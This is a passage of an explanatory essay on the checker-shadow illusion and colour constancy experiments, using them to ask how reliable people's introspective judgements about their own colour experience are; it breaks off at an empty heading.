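# Colour illusions and inconsistent colour reports as evidence about how well we know our own experience

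## Four judgements about one picture

A colour illusion is a picture or scene in which colours look different from what physical measurements would suggest. Two patches that send identical light to the eye may look different, or two that send different light may look alike. People also describe colours inconsistently, as when someone calls the same paint chip blue on Monday and green on Friday. Psychologists study such errors mainly to find out how vision works, but philosophers have also used them as evidence about how well people know their own experience. If someone can be wrong about whether two greys are the same, can they also be wrong about how the greys look, or about what it is like to see them?

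When someone makes a mistake about colour, it matters what the mistake is about. Light from a patch reaches the eye, and the patch looks a certain way to the viewer. The viewer may then compare it with another patch, perhaps one remembered from earlier, and may name its colour. An error can occur at any of these stages, and an error about the patch is not by itself an error about the experience. One famous picture helps to distinguish the stages.

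### The picture

Adelson (1995), a vision scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew the checker-shadow illusion. It shows a board of alternating light and dark grey squares, with a green cylinder towards the upper right that casts a shadow down and to the left, across the middle. A dark square outside the shadow is labelled A, and a light square inside it is labelled B. Lighter squares surround A and darker squares surround B. Almost everyone who sees the picture takes A to be much darker than B, but the two squares are the same grey on the page or screen.

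"Is one darker than the other?" asks the text beside the picture in Illusions Index's *Adelson's Checker-Shadow Illusion*, before inviting the reader to uncover the truth. The question sounds simple, but a viewer who answers it could be taking a stand on any of four claims:

- The two regions of the picture send the same light to my eye.
- The two squares on the depicted board have the same paint.
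- A looks darker than B to me.
- My experience of A differs from my experience of B.

A typical viewer seeing the picture for the first time says that both the light and the paint differ. The viewer also accepts that A looks darker and, if asked, that the two experiences differ. Some of these answers can be wrong while others are right.

### Light and paint

About the light, the typical viewer is wrong. The quantity in question is luminance, the amount of light reaching the eye from a patch, weighted by the eye's sensitivity. Adelson's laboratory offers four ways of comparing the two regions in Perceptual Science Group @ MIT's *More Evidence*. The quickest is to open the image in an editing program and click on each square with the eyedropper tool, which returns 120 for red, for green and for blue in both places, on a scale that runs from 0 to 255. A photometer, an instrument that measures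 light, settles the matter for whatever screen or print the viewer actually has to hand. The other two methods need only scissors. One can cut two holes in a piece of card and lay it over the picture so that nothing but A and B shows through, or print the picture, cut out the squares and hold them side by side. (Some printers, laser printers especially, boost the contrast at edges and so lay down slightly different greys.)

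A viewer who lays the card over the picture, unlike one who uses the instruments, is still judging by eye. The viewer is persuaded because A and B now look alike, and this new appearance seems a better guide to the light than the old one. It is a better guide, but we know that from the photometer. The two conflicting appearances alone would not settle whether the light from A and B is the same.

The typical viewer is right about the paint. The reflectance of a matt surface is the share of incoming light that it sends back, which is roughly how light its paint is. Suppose 100 units of light fall on square A, and the shadow lets only 50 through to square B. If each square sends back 30 units, then A has a reflectance of 0.3 and B has 0.6. A shaded square that sends back as much light as a lit one must therefore have lighter paint.

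No such board exists, so nobody can test its surface. But light and dark squares alternate, and counting along the rows shows that A and B are on squares of opposite colours. Anyone who doubts this can set up a real chequerboard with a lamp and a tin can. Illusions Index points out that in a real scene with one light source, the tile in A's position would be the darker one.

For this reason, *Explanation*, by Adelson's Perceptual Science Group at MIT, counts the effect as a success of vision, whose job is to find out about objects rather than measure light. The Illusions Index agrees but also describes the illusion as a false conclusion, because the page contains no real shadow to allow for. The two descriptions are compatible, because the viewer's answer is right about the board and wrong about the ink. Vision reaches that answer using local contrast and the soft edges of shadows.

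### Looks and experiences

The look of a patch is how it appears to a given person on a given occasion, whatever its paint or pixel value. Nearly every viewer says that A looks darker than B, and there is little reason to doubt them. Macmillan's *Adelson's Checker Shadow Illusion*, a psychology textbook caption, states that B "certainly appears" brighter, and only then that the greys match.

The words "seems" and "appears" can describe either how a thing looks or what someone believes about it. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense Data* (2021) reports that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm called the second use "epistemic". In this sense, to say that a thing seems to shrink is to affirm that it does shrink. Someone who has used the eyedropper no longer thinks that A is darker than B, so A no longer seems darker in the epistemic sense, but it still looks darker.

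To check a viewer's report that A looks darker than B, one could give the viewer a separate grey patch with a dial and ask for two settings, one that looks like A and one that looks like B. If the viewer makes the patch darker for A, the settings support the report. This is useful evidence, and it would expose someone who was joking or had misheard the question. But the viewer still decides when the patch looks like A or B, so the test supports one judgement about looks with two more.

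The claim that my experience of A differs from my experience of B goes slightly further than the judgement that A looks darker than B, because it adds that the viewer has a response to each square and that the responses differ. On at least one theory, the judgement can be true when the claim about experience is false. Papineau (2015), in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, argues that people can often see immediately that two adjacent surfaces differ in colour without first having a different conscious response to each. Papineau's cases are pairs of very similar shades, such as two oranges, but A and B look so different that a viewer might well respond to one as dark grey and to the other as light grey even if Papineau is right. Still, we need some theory of what colour experience consists of to infer how many experiences there are, and how they differ, from how the squares look.

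This claim is the hardest of the four to check, because no instrument measures experiences the way a photometer measures light. A brain scan could help only after researchers had matched scans to experiences in people whose reports they already trusted. Most viewers are probably right that their experiences differ, but the support for this comes from their own reports and from whatever theory connects experiences with how things look.

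### Introspection, reliability and infallibility

A phenomenal judgement is a judgement about what one's own experience is like, such as "this looks darker to me than that". People ordinarily reach such judgements by introspection, the process by which they form judgements about their own current mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) sets out three minimum conditions for introspection. It must aim at judgements about the mind and not the outside world, which rules out reading off pixel values, since that tells the viewer about the screen. It must concern only one's own mind, so a viewer who hears a friend gasp as the card goes over the picture learns about the friend, which is not introspection. It must also concern what is going on now or has only just passed, so a viewer who recalls that A looked darker last week is relying on memory, although the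 present recollection is open to introspection.

Many philosophers add that introspection has to be fairly direct. A psychologist might reason that, because this is the checker-shadow picture and her eyesight is normal, A must look darker to her. Her conclusion is true and concerns her own present experience, but she inferred it from textbook knowledge, so on this view it isn't introspection.

People can easily switch between judging the world and judging their own experience without noticing. An experimenter can ask whether a light flashed or whether the viewer had an experience of a flash, and the two questions seem very similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they sometimes differ in important ways, as with known illusions. A viewer who knows the trick in Adelson's picture will correctly say both that the greys are the same and that A looks darker.

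A kind of judgement is reliable if it is true in most of the cases in which a person makes it. It is infallible if it is never wrong, and philosophers usually mean that it cannot be wrong, so that if I judge that I am in a certain mental state, then necessarily I am in it. One mistake is enough to refute a claim to infallibility, but refuting a claim to reliability takes many mistakes in the kind of judgement the claim is about. Viewers regularly misjudge the light coming from A and B, which counts against their reliability about luminance but not against their reliability about how things look to them.

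A further idea, incorrigibility, lies between these two. It holds that nobody else could ever show that the person is mistaken. Alston (1971) named it and separated it from infallibility in *Varieties of Privileged Access*. If a viewer insists that A and B look exactly alike but sets the dial much darker for A every time, someone who believes in incorrigibility will say that the viewer's word must stand, however odd the settings. Someone who thinks introspection is merely reliable can say that the viewer is probably wrong about how A and B look.

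### Registering, comparing and classifying

Phenomenal judgements come in more than one form. A viewer who looks at square A and thinks only "it is like this" is registering, which means judging that an experience is like this while having it, without reference to any other experience or stored standard. A viewer who thinks "A looks darker than B" is comparing, which means judging that two experiences, or the looks of two things, are the same or different. A viewer who thinks "A looks charcoal" is classifying, which means placing an experience under a general concept or word.

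A viewer can classify a colour wrongly because they are mistaken about which greys count as charcoal, or because they say the wrong word by accident. Such a slip need not be a mistake about the experience. Jackson (1973), in *Is there a good argument against the incorrigibility thesis?*, illustrates this with a Frenchman who knows no English but can believe that he is in pain without believing anything about the English word "pain". So misapplying a colour word does not show that someone also misjudged the colour experience.

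Comparing brings in a second item, which adds sources of error. By the time the viewer attends to B, the look of A may be only a memory, though a very recent one. The viewer may also start comparing the paint instead of the looks. Registering leaves much less room for error, because the experience doesn't have to be matched with anything else. Whether it leaves any room at all is disputed, as is whether "it is like this" is substantial enough to count as a judgement.

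The two claims about Adelson's picture that concern the viewer's own mind are both comparisons. If a viewer did get one wrong, that would be evidence about how well the viewer makes comparisons. We would need a further argument to show that the viewer had failed to register how A looked or how B looked.

### The claim to special certainty

Philosophers have long held that judgements about present experience are safer than judgements about the world. In the First Meditation (1641), Descartes resolved not to accept anything open to doubt, and found that his senses had sometimes deceived him. In the Second Meditation, he granted that the light, noise and heat around him might belong to a dream, but held that he certainly seemed to see, hear and grow warm, and that "this cannot be false".

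John Locke, in a 1690 passage that Alston quotes, extended the certainty to comparisons. He thought that people can't be more certain of anything than of what their own ideas are like, and that when they notice a difference between two ideas, the difference is really there. David Hume wrote half a century later that sensations must "appear in every particular what they are, and be what they appear".

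In the early twentieth century G. E. Moore and Bertrand Russell gave the thought a technical form, which C. D. Broad, H. H. Price and A. J. Ayer then developed. They held that in perception a person is directly aware of a sense datum, such as a patch of colour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mostly agreed that sense data have the properties they appear to have, and that people know those properties with certainty. Price held that someone looking at a tomato in good light can doubt that a tomato, or any physical object, is there, but not that a bulgy patch of red exists. On this theory a viewer of Adelson's picture would be aware of two grey data, one darker than the other, whatever the shades of the ink. The viewer would need no further inference to get from "A looks darker than B" to "my experience of A differs from my experience of B".

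Philosophers in this tradition did not all agree. Moore entertained the idea that the datum is part of the object's own surface, in which case a round penny seen at an angle presents a round datum that only seems elliptical. A. C. Ewing saw no contradiction in supposing that he might make mistakes in introspection, but he could not help being certain and did not think he ought to be otherwise.

David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher, made an early case against infallibility in *Is Introspective Knowledge Incorrigible?* (1963). By "incorrigible" he meant what infallible means here, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* explains. He argued that it is logically possible for a sincere report of one's own present experience to be false, though he called a report of a pain felt a few seconds ago a paradigm of something that, as a matter of fact, nobody could doubt. Jackson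 replied ten years later that no argument yet offered had established even the possibility of error about one's present pain or after-image. Most philosophers and psychologists have since sided with Armstrong, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes infallibility as almost uniformly rejected. Reliability is still in dispute, and Eric Schwitzgebel is the best-known defender of the view that people go badly wrong even about their current visual experience.

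## How the checker-shadow illusion works

A viewer of Adelson's picture is usually right about the paint and wrong about the light. Both results follow from the way light gets from a surface to the eye. The luminance of a matt surface is its reflectance multiplied by its illumination, the amount of light that falls on it:

luminance = reflectance × illumination

If square A has a reflectance of 0.24 and receives 100 units of light, it sends 24 units to the eye. If square B has a reflectance of 0.60 and the shadow cuts its light to 40 units, it also sends 24. The eye receives only the product of reflectance and light, so it can't tell from one patch how much each contributed. White paint typically has a reflectance of about 0.85 and black paint about 0.05, so a patch that sends 24 units could be white paint in 28 units of light, black paint in 480, or any grey in between. Researchers agree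 that vision copes with this ambiguity by comparing different regions of the image (Blakeslee and McCourt, 2015, *What visual illusions tell us about underlying neural mechanisms and observer strategies*), but they disagree about which regions it compares and how.

With these two paints and this shadow, the squares on the board send the following amounts to the eye:

| | Dark paint (0.24) | Light paint (0.60) |
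|---|---|---|
| In the light (100 units) | 24 (square A) | 60 |
| In the shadow (40 units) | 9.6 | 24 (square B) |

### Four explanations

The oldest explanation still in use is contrast. A's neighbours send 60 units and B's send 9.6, so A has 0.4 times the luminance of the squares around it and B has 2.5 times. In the nineteenth century Ernst Mach and Ewald Hering proposed that neighbouring elements of the nervous system act on one another, and physiologists later found cells in the eye that are excited by light in one spot and inhibited by light just around it. Such cells respond more to differences in light than to the amount of it. Contrast explains the simplest lightness illusion well, in which a grey patch looks lighter on a black ground than on a white one. If it also fully explains Adelson's picture, the shadow matters only because it darkens B's neighbours, and someone who did not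 see it as a shadow would have the same illusion.

An experiment by Sinha and colleagues at MIT favours the contrast explanation. They drew a cube that seemed to be lit from one side, but the face that looked brighter sent less light to the eye than the face that looked shaded. They put identical grey dots on the two faces. If vision corrected for the apparent shadow, the dot on the shaded face should look lighter, because it sends the eye as much light as the other dot while seeming to receive less. It looked darker, as contrast predicts, because the face around it was sending more light.

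A second explanation gives the shadow a larger role. Adelson's MIT Perceptual Science Group holds that the visual system uses cues in the image to work out where the shadow is, and then compensates for it. Shadows often have soft edges and paint usually has sharp ones, so the visual system tends to disregard gradual changes in light. The visible cylinder is another cue, as are the X-shaped junctions where four checks meet. A shadow dims everything beneath it in the same proportion, so the lighter of two paints stays lighter when the shadow crosses them both (60 against 24 in the light, 24 against 9.6 in the shade). Where four checks meet, light and dark swap places across each edge, which no single shadow could cause, so those edges must be edges of paint.

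On this account, disrupting the cues should weaken the illusion. *Simple Assumptions to Improve Markov Illuminance and Reflectance*, a paper on computer models of lightness, describes a simplified version of the picture in which the illusion becomes much weaker or disappears when the shadow's boundary lies along the edges of the checks instead of cutting across them. No check then lies partly in shadow, so the boundary could as easily be a change of paint.

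The idea that vision discounts gradual changes is older than Adelson's picture. Edwin Land, the inventor of the Polaroid camera, showed people a patchwork of grey papers under uneven light and proposed that vision works out how things look by emphasising edges and playing down gradients. According to *Edges and gradients in lightness illusions*, Land's display and Adelson's are really the same experiment, though Land never called his an illusion.

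Edges alone can't determine how light a patch is, because they give only ratios. A patch with four times the reflectance of its neighbour might be near-white beside mid-grey, or mid-grey beside black. *An anchoring theory of lightness perception* (Gilchrist and colleagues, 1999) proposes that vision sets the scale with an anchor, roughly by treating the region with the highest luminance as white and scaling other regions from it. Gilchrist tested this with people who put their heads inside a large dome painted only in black and grey. To them, the black looked grey and the grey looked white.

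In a complex scene, vision anchors each patch twice, once within its local region and once within the whole image, and the look of the patch is a compromise. The table above gives a rough idea of how this would work. Within the shadow, B has the highest luminance, so locally it counts as white, with a reflectance of 0.85. In the lit region A has 24/60 of the highest luminance, which makes it 0.34. Measured against the whole picture, both squares come out at 0.34. If the local and global values count equally, A should look like paint of 0.34 and B like paint of about 0.60. (The equal weighting is only for illustration. In the theory it varies with the scene, and a region with many distinct patches counts for more.)

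Anchoring theory differs from the shadow account most clearly in the errors it predicts. Gilchrist's group reported that people judged a dark grey paper in a spotlight to be lighter than a white paper outside it, a mistake they would not have made if they had allowed correctly for the spotlight. Blakeslee and McCourt reply that these people were probably matching how bright the papers looked, although they were asked about the paint, and that what people match depends partly on their instructions.

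Dale Purves and Beau Lotto offered a fourth explanation. Hermann von Helmholtz had argued in the nineteenth century that perception involves unconscious inference, so that a viewer takes the patch in stronger light to have darker paint. Purves and Lotto proposed instead that people see, without inference, whatever has most often produced similar images in the past of the species and of the individual. A patch that sends 24 units of light, among patches that send 9.6 and beside a soft dark boundary, has usually been light paint in dim light, so B looks that way. The effect should therefore be stronger in pictures that are more typical of shaded scenes. Testing this independently of the illusion requires measuring real scenes and counting how often each source occurs.

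Murray's (2020) *A model of lightness perception guided by probabilistic assumptions about lighting and reflectance* makes this idea more exact with a computer model that starts from a few simple assumptions about which patterns of lighting and paint are likely. The model reproduces several strong illusions. Many of the rules of anchoring theory also follow from assumptions of this kind, so the two approaches may be less opposed than they look.

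### The size of the effect

Maertens, Wichmann and Shapley (2015), in *Context affects lightness at the level of surfaces*, measured the effect with a version of the checker-shadow picture on a monitor. The checks corresponding to A and B each had a luminance of 58 candelas per square metre. Eight observers brightened or darkened a separate square, set in a small checkerboard of random greys, until it looked like the check being matched. They made five settings for each check.

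The average setting was 58 for the check outside the shadow (A) and 113 for the check inside it (B), so B looked like a patch that sent out almost twice as much light as B did. Maertens and colleagues think the exact figure of 58 for A is a coincidence that results from the average grey they happened to put around the adjustable square. The settings measure the gap between how A and B look, and don't show that people see A accurately and misperceive only B.

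The observers agreed closely enough that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, with odds of less than one in a thousand. There were only eight of them, but three returned with five new people for a control experiment, which gave estimates of 58 and 115. A plainer display, with one square on a light area and an identical one on a dark area, produced settings of 51 and 95. Much of the effect therefore remains without a board or a cylinder, as one would expect if contrast causes a large part of it.

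The same team then showed that how light a surface looks does not depend only on its contrast with its immediate surround. They placed a small ellipse on each check. The ellipses had the same luminance, and so did the checks, so each ellipse had the same contrast with its surround. The ellipse on the shaded check still looked lighter, by 60 candelas per square metre on average, about as large a gap as between the checks themselves. When the ellipses had blurred edges, which made them look like spots of light rather than painted shapes, the gap fell to 19. Contrast theories that include more distant edges can explain the result for the sharp ellipses, but existing theories of that type do not predict that blurring would matter.

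When one man adjusted one ellipse to match the other, he evidently matched the light they sent, although he described their appearance quite differently. Maertens and colleagues left his settings out of that analysis, in effect treating his words as a better guide than his button presses to how the ellipses looked to him.

### Which explanations are still in play

No single theory is generally accepted. Murray (2021) reviews two decades of experiments on complex scenes and discusses probabilistic models, anchoring theory, models based on filters that respond to contrast, and the statistics of natural scenes. Murray lists better models of complex scenes as an open problem. Later work has mostly narrowed what each approach can explain.

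Zeiner and Maertens (2014), in *Linking luminance and lightness by global contrast normalization*, asked four observers to match checks of ten different reflectances, seen in plain view, with a cylinder casting a shadow, or through one of four transparent sheets. They compared five predictors of the matches, including raw luminance, contrast and anchoring theory. The best was a check's contrast with its surroundings, rescaled for the range of contrasts in that part of the image. It did almost as well as the true reflectances, which also means that the observers came close to matching the paint. But Wiebel, Singh and Maertens (2016), in *Testing the role of Michelson contrast for the perception of surface lightness*, found that this contrast model failed when they made the neighbouring checks all light or all dark, which affected the look of the target less than the model predicted. The model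 also has to divide the image into regions before it can rescale contrasts, and it does not explain how vision does that.

Researchers also dispute how much of the scene matters. Minjung Kim, then a doctoral student in Murray's laboratory at York University, studied a pattern in which two identical diamonds look very different. Over thousands of trials, she randomly varied the luminance of the pattern's elements and recorded which diamond people judged lighter. Only elements very close to the diamonds affected the answers, which is hard to reconcile with theories in which vision first works out the lighting of the whole scene. However, *Understanding the image cues driving the switch from brightness to lightness responses* (2026) reports an experiment in which 123 people viewed versions of a related picture by Adelson, which shows a block made of light and dark cubes. Different groups saw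 it upright or upside down, and lit from the left or the right, with various parts deleted. The effect was strongest in upright pictures lit from the top left that kept the panels next to the test patches, so both nearby context and features of the whole scene mattered.

Saha, Konkle and Alvarez (2026), in *A Unified Account of Lightness Illusions via Edge-Based Reconstruction of Natural Images*, trained neural networks to rebuild photographs of natural scenes from their edges alone. The networks reproduced a wide range of lightness illusions, including some that researchers had taken as evidence of reasoning about lighting and three-dimensional shape. This weakens the case that human vision estimates the lighting, since a system can produce the illusions without doing so explicitly, but it doesn't rule out such an estimate. Because the networks learned from natural images, their success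 also gives some support to the idea that learned statistics contribute to the illusions.

All these theories try to explain why A looks darker than B, and none implies that A and B look the same to a viewer who then misreports how they look.

### What changes when the viewer knows

Learning that the two squares match does not make them look alike. Vuilleumier warns in *Adelson's Checkershadow Illusion*, an interactive version of the picture, that it may be hard to convince oneself of the match by looking. One of the eight observers in the Berlin experiment was an author who knew that the two checks sent out equal light. The team excluded a different observer's settings, so this knowledge doesn't seem to have made the author match the light from the checks instead of how they looked.

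Changing the picture can remove the illusion. In a popular demonstration, a strip of the same grey runs from A to B, and the two squares then look the same. The arithmetic above may explain why. The light from a uniformly painted strip would drop from 24 units to 9.6 where the strip entered the shadow. This strip sends 24 units along its whole length, so it doesn't look like part of the board, and it covers some of the edges that set each square off from its neighbours. According to *The paradoxical Checker Shadow illusion* (2023), the strip breaks the effect for the squares it overlays. In another version, two squares that stick out from the side of the board also lose the effect, while the rest of the board keeps it. How the squares look can also change from moment to moment as attention moves.

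The strip shows that the light from A and B was the same all along. People sometimes conclude that the squares also looked the same all along, but adding the strip changes how they look, and removing it reverses the change. A viewer who says "A looks darker" without the strip and "they look the same" with it can be right both times, because each judgement is about how the squares look at the time.

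### From the illusion to introspective error

Someone who wants to use the picture against introspection could argue as follows:

1. Viewers sincerely judge that A is darker than B.
2. A and B are the same grey.
3. So the viewers' judgement is false.
4. That judgement is about the viewers' own colour experience.
5. So the viewers are wrong about their own colour experience.
6. Nearly everyone makes this mistake, with good lighting and plenty of time, so people's judgements about their colour experience are not reliable.

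The fourth premise is the weak one. In premise 2, "the same grey" means the same light or the same pixel value. That makes the viewers' judgement false only if they were judging the light or the pixels, in which case the judgement was not about their experience. If they instead meant "A looks darker to me", premise 4 is true, but premise 2 doesn't show they were wrong, because two patches can send the same light and look different. The argument seems to work only when "A is darker" changes meaning partway through.

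A defender might add the premise that patches which send the same light to the eye always produce the same experience. The viewers would then be wrong about how the checks look, but the premise is very implausible. The dispute among vision scientists is about how surroundings alter the way a patch looks, and the observers' settings of 58 and 113 are what we would expect if the two checks looked different. The defender would have to say that nearly everyone's settings and spoken reports are both wrong, and the only reason to say so would be the added premise.

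The argument could also be defended by pointing to viewers' astonishment when the card goes over the picture, which shows that they had a false belief. They assumed that if two patches look this different, the patches must differ on the page. This belief about how looks relate to light is at least close to a belief about their experience, and the mistake shows that people have a poor grasp of how their own vision works. But a person can be mistaken about what causes an experience and still be right about what the experience is like. A patient who blames a headache on the weather, when the cause is a tight hat, may still describe the pain accurately.

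None of this proves that "A looks darker to me" is true. It removes one reason for thinking that it is false.

### What calling it an illusion takes for granted

Defenders of introspection can also use this picture. Calling it an illusion means that the squares don't look the way they are, and the evidence for how they look comes from viewers' reports. Someone who thought viewers were usually wrong about how A and B look would therefore have no reason to believe there is an illusion. Researchers rely on such reports in practice, as when the Berlin team believed the man's description over his settings.

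This is a fair point against anyone who uses the picture to show that people never know how things look to them, but it is less clear how much more it shows. It concerns one comparison, between two squares that look very different, and people might still do badly when the difference is slight or when they have to describe a single colour. It also supports at most the view that people are reliable, not that they are infallible. And everyone who calls the picture an illusion could be wrong about a claim they all take for granted.

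A sceptic could also describe the effect without mentioning how the squares look. A researcher can record that uninformed viewers misjudge the light without asking anyone about experience. Similarly, researchers can test the networks trained by Saha and colleagues by comparing the greys that a network produces for identical parts of an image.

That description works less well for informed viewers. They no longer misjudge the light, yet they insist that the picture still fools the eye. The sceptic can say that they are still inclined to judge that the light differs but have learned to resist the inclination. Illusionists, who deny that experiences have felt qualities, may welcome this description. But it creates a problem for an argument from the picture, because if viewers have only an inclination to misjudge the light, and no look to report, they are not misreporting how A and B look.

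## Whether colour comparisons fit one set of looks

The reports about Adelson's picture discussed so far concern one pair of squares, but a viewer can compare any two patches on the board. A natural explanation of the answers is that the viewer has an inner picture with a single shade at each place, and says that one patch looks darker than another because it is darker in that picture. If no such picture could fit all of a person's answers, then either some of the answers are wrong or the way things look is not much like a picture.

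One way to test whether a viewer's colour comparisons fit one set of looks is to try to give each patch a number for how light it looks, so that any patch the viewer says looks darker than another has the lower number. With a finite number of patches, this is possible unless the answers run in a circle, as when the viewer says that P looks darker than Q, Q darker than R, and R darker than P. (Answers of "the same" raise a different problem, matching chains, in which each patch matches its neighbour but the ends differ.) A stricter test also uses the viewer's judgements about the size of differences. If the step from P to R looks larger than the step from P to Q, the gap between the numbers for P and R must also be larger than the gap between those for P and Q.

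### A shadow that is half removed

In the checker-shadow illusion, viewers can plainly see the shadow, and light squares look somewhat darker inside it than outside. People often explain the illusion by saying that the brain corrects the image for the shadow and shows us the corrected version. Taken literally, this can't be right, because if the brain removed the shadow, B, the light square inside it, would look just as light as the light squares outside. The literal explanation also puts a little person inside the head, whom philosophers call a homunculus, to look at the corrected picture, and it doesn't explain how that person sees.

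A defender of the inner picture can reply that the brain removes only part of the shadow. On the board described earlier, the shadow cut the light to 40 per cent. Suppose that in the inner picture it cuts the light only to 70 per cent:

| | Dark paint | Light paint |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the shadow | 24 (square A) | 60 |
| Inside the shadow | 16.8 | 42 (square B) |

B is now lighter than A, and both paints are darker in the shadow than out of it. Most viewers report this order, and any figure between 40 and 100 per cent would give the same order. So the usual reports fit one set of looks.

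A rival proposal is that viewers' judgements of darkness are inconsistent, so no single image could fit them all. The main reason to think so is that the shadow itself looks very dark. Some people become confused when they ask themselves whether the shadow makes more difference than the paint, and occasionally A and B suddenly look the same.

Compared with a light square outside the shadow, at 60, B has the same paint but is in shadow, while A has the same light but darker paint. If the shadow seems to darken a square at least as much as dark paint does, B should look at least as dark as A. If a viewer says that the shadow has this much effect, but also that A looks darker than B, no picture with one shade at each place can fit both answers.

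It is unclear how many viewers would give both answers, and one supporter of the proposal concedes that the inconsistency may be imaginary. Also, when viewers remark on the shadow, they may mean that little light seems to fall there, not that the squares in it look dark grey. People can find a room dim without thinking that the paper in it looks grey.

Dial settings can't show which of the two proposals is right. The observers in the Berlin experiment gave one number to the check outside the shadow and another to the check inside it, and a single picture can always be painted to match such numbers, whatever they are. To find an inconsistency, experimenters would have to ask viewers, always in the same words, to compare many pairs of checks directly, and then repeat the questions.

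They would then look for circles. Three checks make three pairs, and with two possible answers for each pair there are eight patterns, two of them circular. Someone guessing would therefore produce a circle a quarter of the time, so a few circles among very similar checks would be weak evidence for the inconsistency proposal. The proposal would gain support if viewers kept producing the same circle among checks that look clearly different.

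Experimenters should also ask whether A or B differs more from a light square outside the shadow. If the brain partly removes the shadow, viewers should choose A, even if they describe the shadow as very dark. If they chose B but still said that A looked darker than B, a single shade at each place would not explain both answers.

### Matching the paper or matching the colour

The remark about the dark shadow might be about the paint or the light, and experimenters have found that this difference matters a great deal. They study it as colour constancy, the tendency of a surface to keep the same apparent colour when the lighting changes. Foster (2011), in *Color Constancy*, dates the first systematic behavioural experiments on it to about 25 years earlier.

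In a 1986 experiment, Lawrence Arend and Adam Reeves put two patchworks of coloured squares side by side on a monitor, simulating the same papers under two kinds of daylight. Observers adjusted a square in one patchwork to match the corresponding square in the other. Sometimes they had to match its hue and saturation (roughly, what kind of colour it is and how vivid). At other times they had to make it look as if it were cut from the same piece of paper.

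Researchers score such matches with a constancy index. Suppose a grey paper sends 60 units of light to the eye in the sun and 24 in the shade, and someone adjusts a shaded patch to match the sunlit paper. A setting of 60 matches the light reaching the eye and scores 0, while a setting of 24 matches the paper's surface and scores 1. A setting of 42 scores (60 − 42)/(60 − 24), or 0.5.

Arend and Reeves tested only three observers, whose colour constancy index averaged 0.20 when they matched hue and saturation and 0.52 when they matched the paper, according to *Levels of color constancy from some experimental studies* (Foster, 2017), a table of results from many laboratories. The display was the same for both tasks. Arend later reported that patches matched in hue and saturation when the light from them had about the same chromaticity (colour apart from intensity). Contrast with the surroundings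 shifted the hues in the right direction for constancy, but not by enough.

The difference also appeared in experiments with more observers. Foster's table lists scores of 0.44 for paper and 0.18 for hue, saturation and brightness from four people in a 1991 experiment, and 0.79 and 0.23 from a 1999 experiment. In a 2008 experiment, eight people each made both kinds of judgement about the same displays. They averaged 0.75 when rating whether two squares looked like the same material and 0.35 when rating hue and saturation. When they simply had to say whether the material was the same, they scored 0.77.

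The gap is much smaller when people look at real papers and have time to adapt to each light. One such experiment in the table found 0.69 for paper and 0.56 for hue, saturation and brightness. *Color constancy in real-world settings* (2024) notes that displays with two lights side by side prevent people from adapting fully to either. Some of the disagreement between the two kinds of judgement may therefore come from these unusual viewing conditions.

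Troost and de Weert (1991), in *Naming versus matching in color constancy*, repeated the experiment with fourteen students who did not know its purpose. Each student looked at two clusters of coloured hexagons and adjusted the middle hexagon of one. In one session, the students copied the other middle hexagon as exactly as possible, and their average score was 0.46. In the other session, Troost and de Weert told them that the two clusters were the same patches under different lights and asked them to "imagine what the target field will look like" under the second light. Their average score was then 0.82.

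Students who follow this instruction have to predict how a patch would look somewhere else, which isn't introspection of how it looks now. All the students said they saw colour differences between the two clusters, presumably including when they were matching the papers. In a version where eight other students switched back and forth between the clusters, the scores for matching the object ran from 1.29 to 1.51, depending on the light. These students corrected by more than the light had changed, as people might if they reasoned that the light was redder and so they should add some red.

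Radonjić and Brainard (2016), in *The nature of instructional effects in color constancy*, looked for signs of such reasoning. They measured constancy both by having people adjust a colour and by having them choose between colours. Some people received neutral instructions, some were asked to match the physical light, and some were asked to match the reflectance.

With neutral instructions or instructions about the light, constancy was low, people agreed closely, and the two methods gave similar results. With instructions about reflectance, constancy was high, but people differed widely, the two methods gave different results, and some people improved from one session to the next. Radonjić and Brainard conclude that people in the reflectance group were reasoning explicitly about what the instructions asked for, while the other groups mostly reported how the colours looked.

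If that is right, the two sets of answers do not conflict. Someone who knows about the checker-shadow illusion can similarly say both that the greys are the same and that A looks darker. But the instructions had a smaller effect when Radonjić and Brainard used more naturalistic scenes, so people may not always have to calculate what paper a surface seems to be made of. For example, a shirt half in sunlight looks like a single shirt without anyone having to work this out.

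Experimenters now take some care with the wording. In *Human color constancy in cast shadows* (2025), nine of the twelve observers were new to colour research, and the team set up practice trials so that all twelve would understand what to judge.

### Patches that no setting will match

If visual experience is an inner picture with one shade at each place, a viewer should be able to match two grey patches seen under different lights, and this is easy to test. Suppose the viewer turns a dial that changes one patch smoothly from black to white. At one end of the dial this patch looks darker than its target and at the other end it looks lighter, so at some setting in between the two should look the same.

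Observers sometimes say that they cannot make two surfaces under different lights look the same colour. In an experiment that David Brainard, Wendy Brunt and Jon Speigle reported in 1997, people in a real room adjusted one surface to match another under a different coloured light. At the best setting, the surfaces still looked different. The observers felt that a little more adjustment ought to help, but turning any knob further made the match worse.

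Coloured surfaces differ in hue, saturation and lightness, so one might suspect that the equipment lacked a control for one of these. Alexander Logvinenko and Laurence Maloney examined the simpler case of greys in 2006. Observers rated how different two grey papers looked when the papers could differ in reflectance, in the strength of the light on them, or in both. If a grey's look were only a position on a line from black to white, a change in reflectance could always cancel a change in light, and some pairs under different lights would look identical. But fitting the ratings required two dimensions, one that varied with reflectance and one that varied with the light.

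A simplified example shows how this makes a perfect match impossible. Suppose the difference in how two grey papers look is twice the difference in their paint plus the difference in their light, both measured in steps. If the lights differ by three steps, papers with the same paint have a difference of 3. Making one paper a step lighter or darker raises the difference to 5. The closest match is therefore between papers with the same paint, but they still look different.

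Perhaps the greys looked the same, and the observers adjusted their ratings because they could see that the lights differed. This is harder to believe of the people in Brainard's room, who tried to remove a difference and couldn't.

If perfect matches are not available, it makes sense to ask for the closest match instead. Roshan and Funt (2018), in *Computational color prediction versus least dissimilar matching*, describe an experiment by Logvinenko and Rumi Tokunaga in which four observers looked at a paper under one light and chose the "least dissimilar" of 22 papers under another. The observers did this three times, with real papers and real lights, and the experimenters rearranged the papers between trials. Choosing a paper did not imply that it looked the same as the target.

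These experiments are strong evidence against an inner picture with one shade at each place, but they are compatible with a picture that gives each place two values, such as how light its paint looks and how brightly lit the place looks.

### The grey banana

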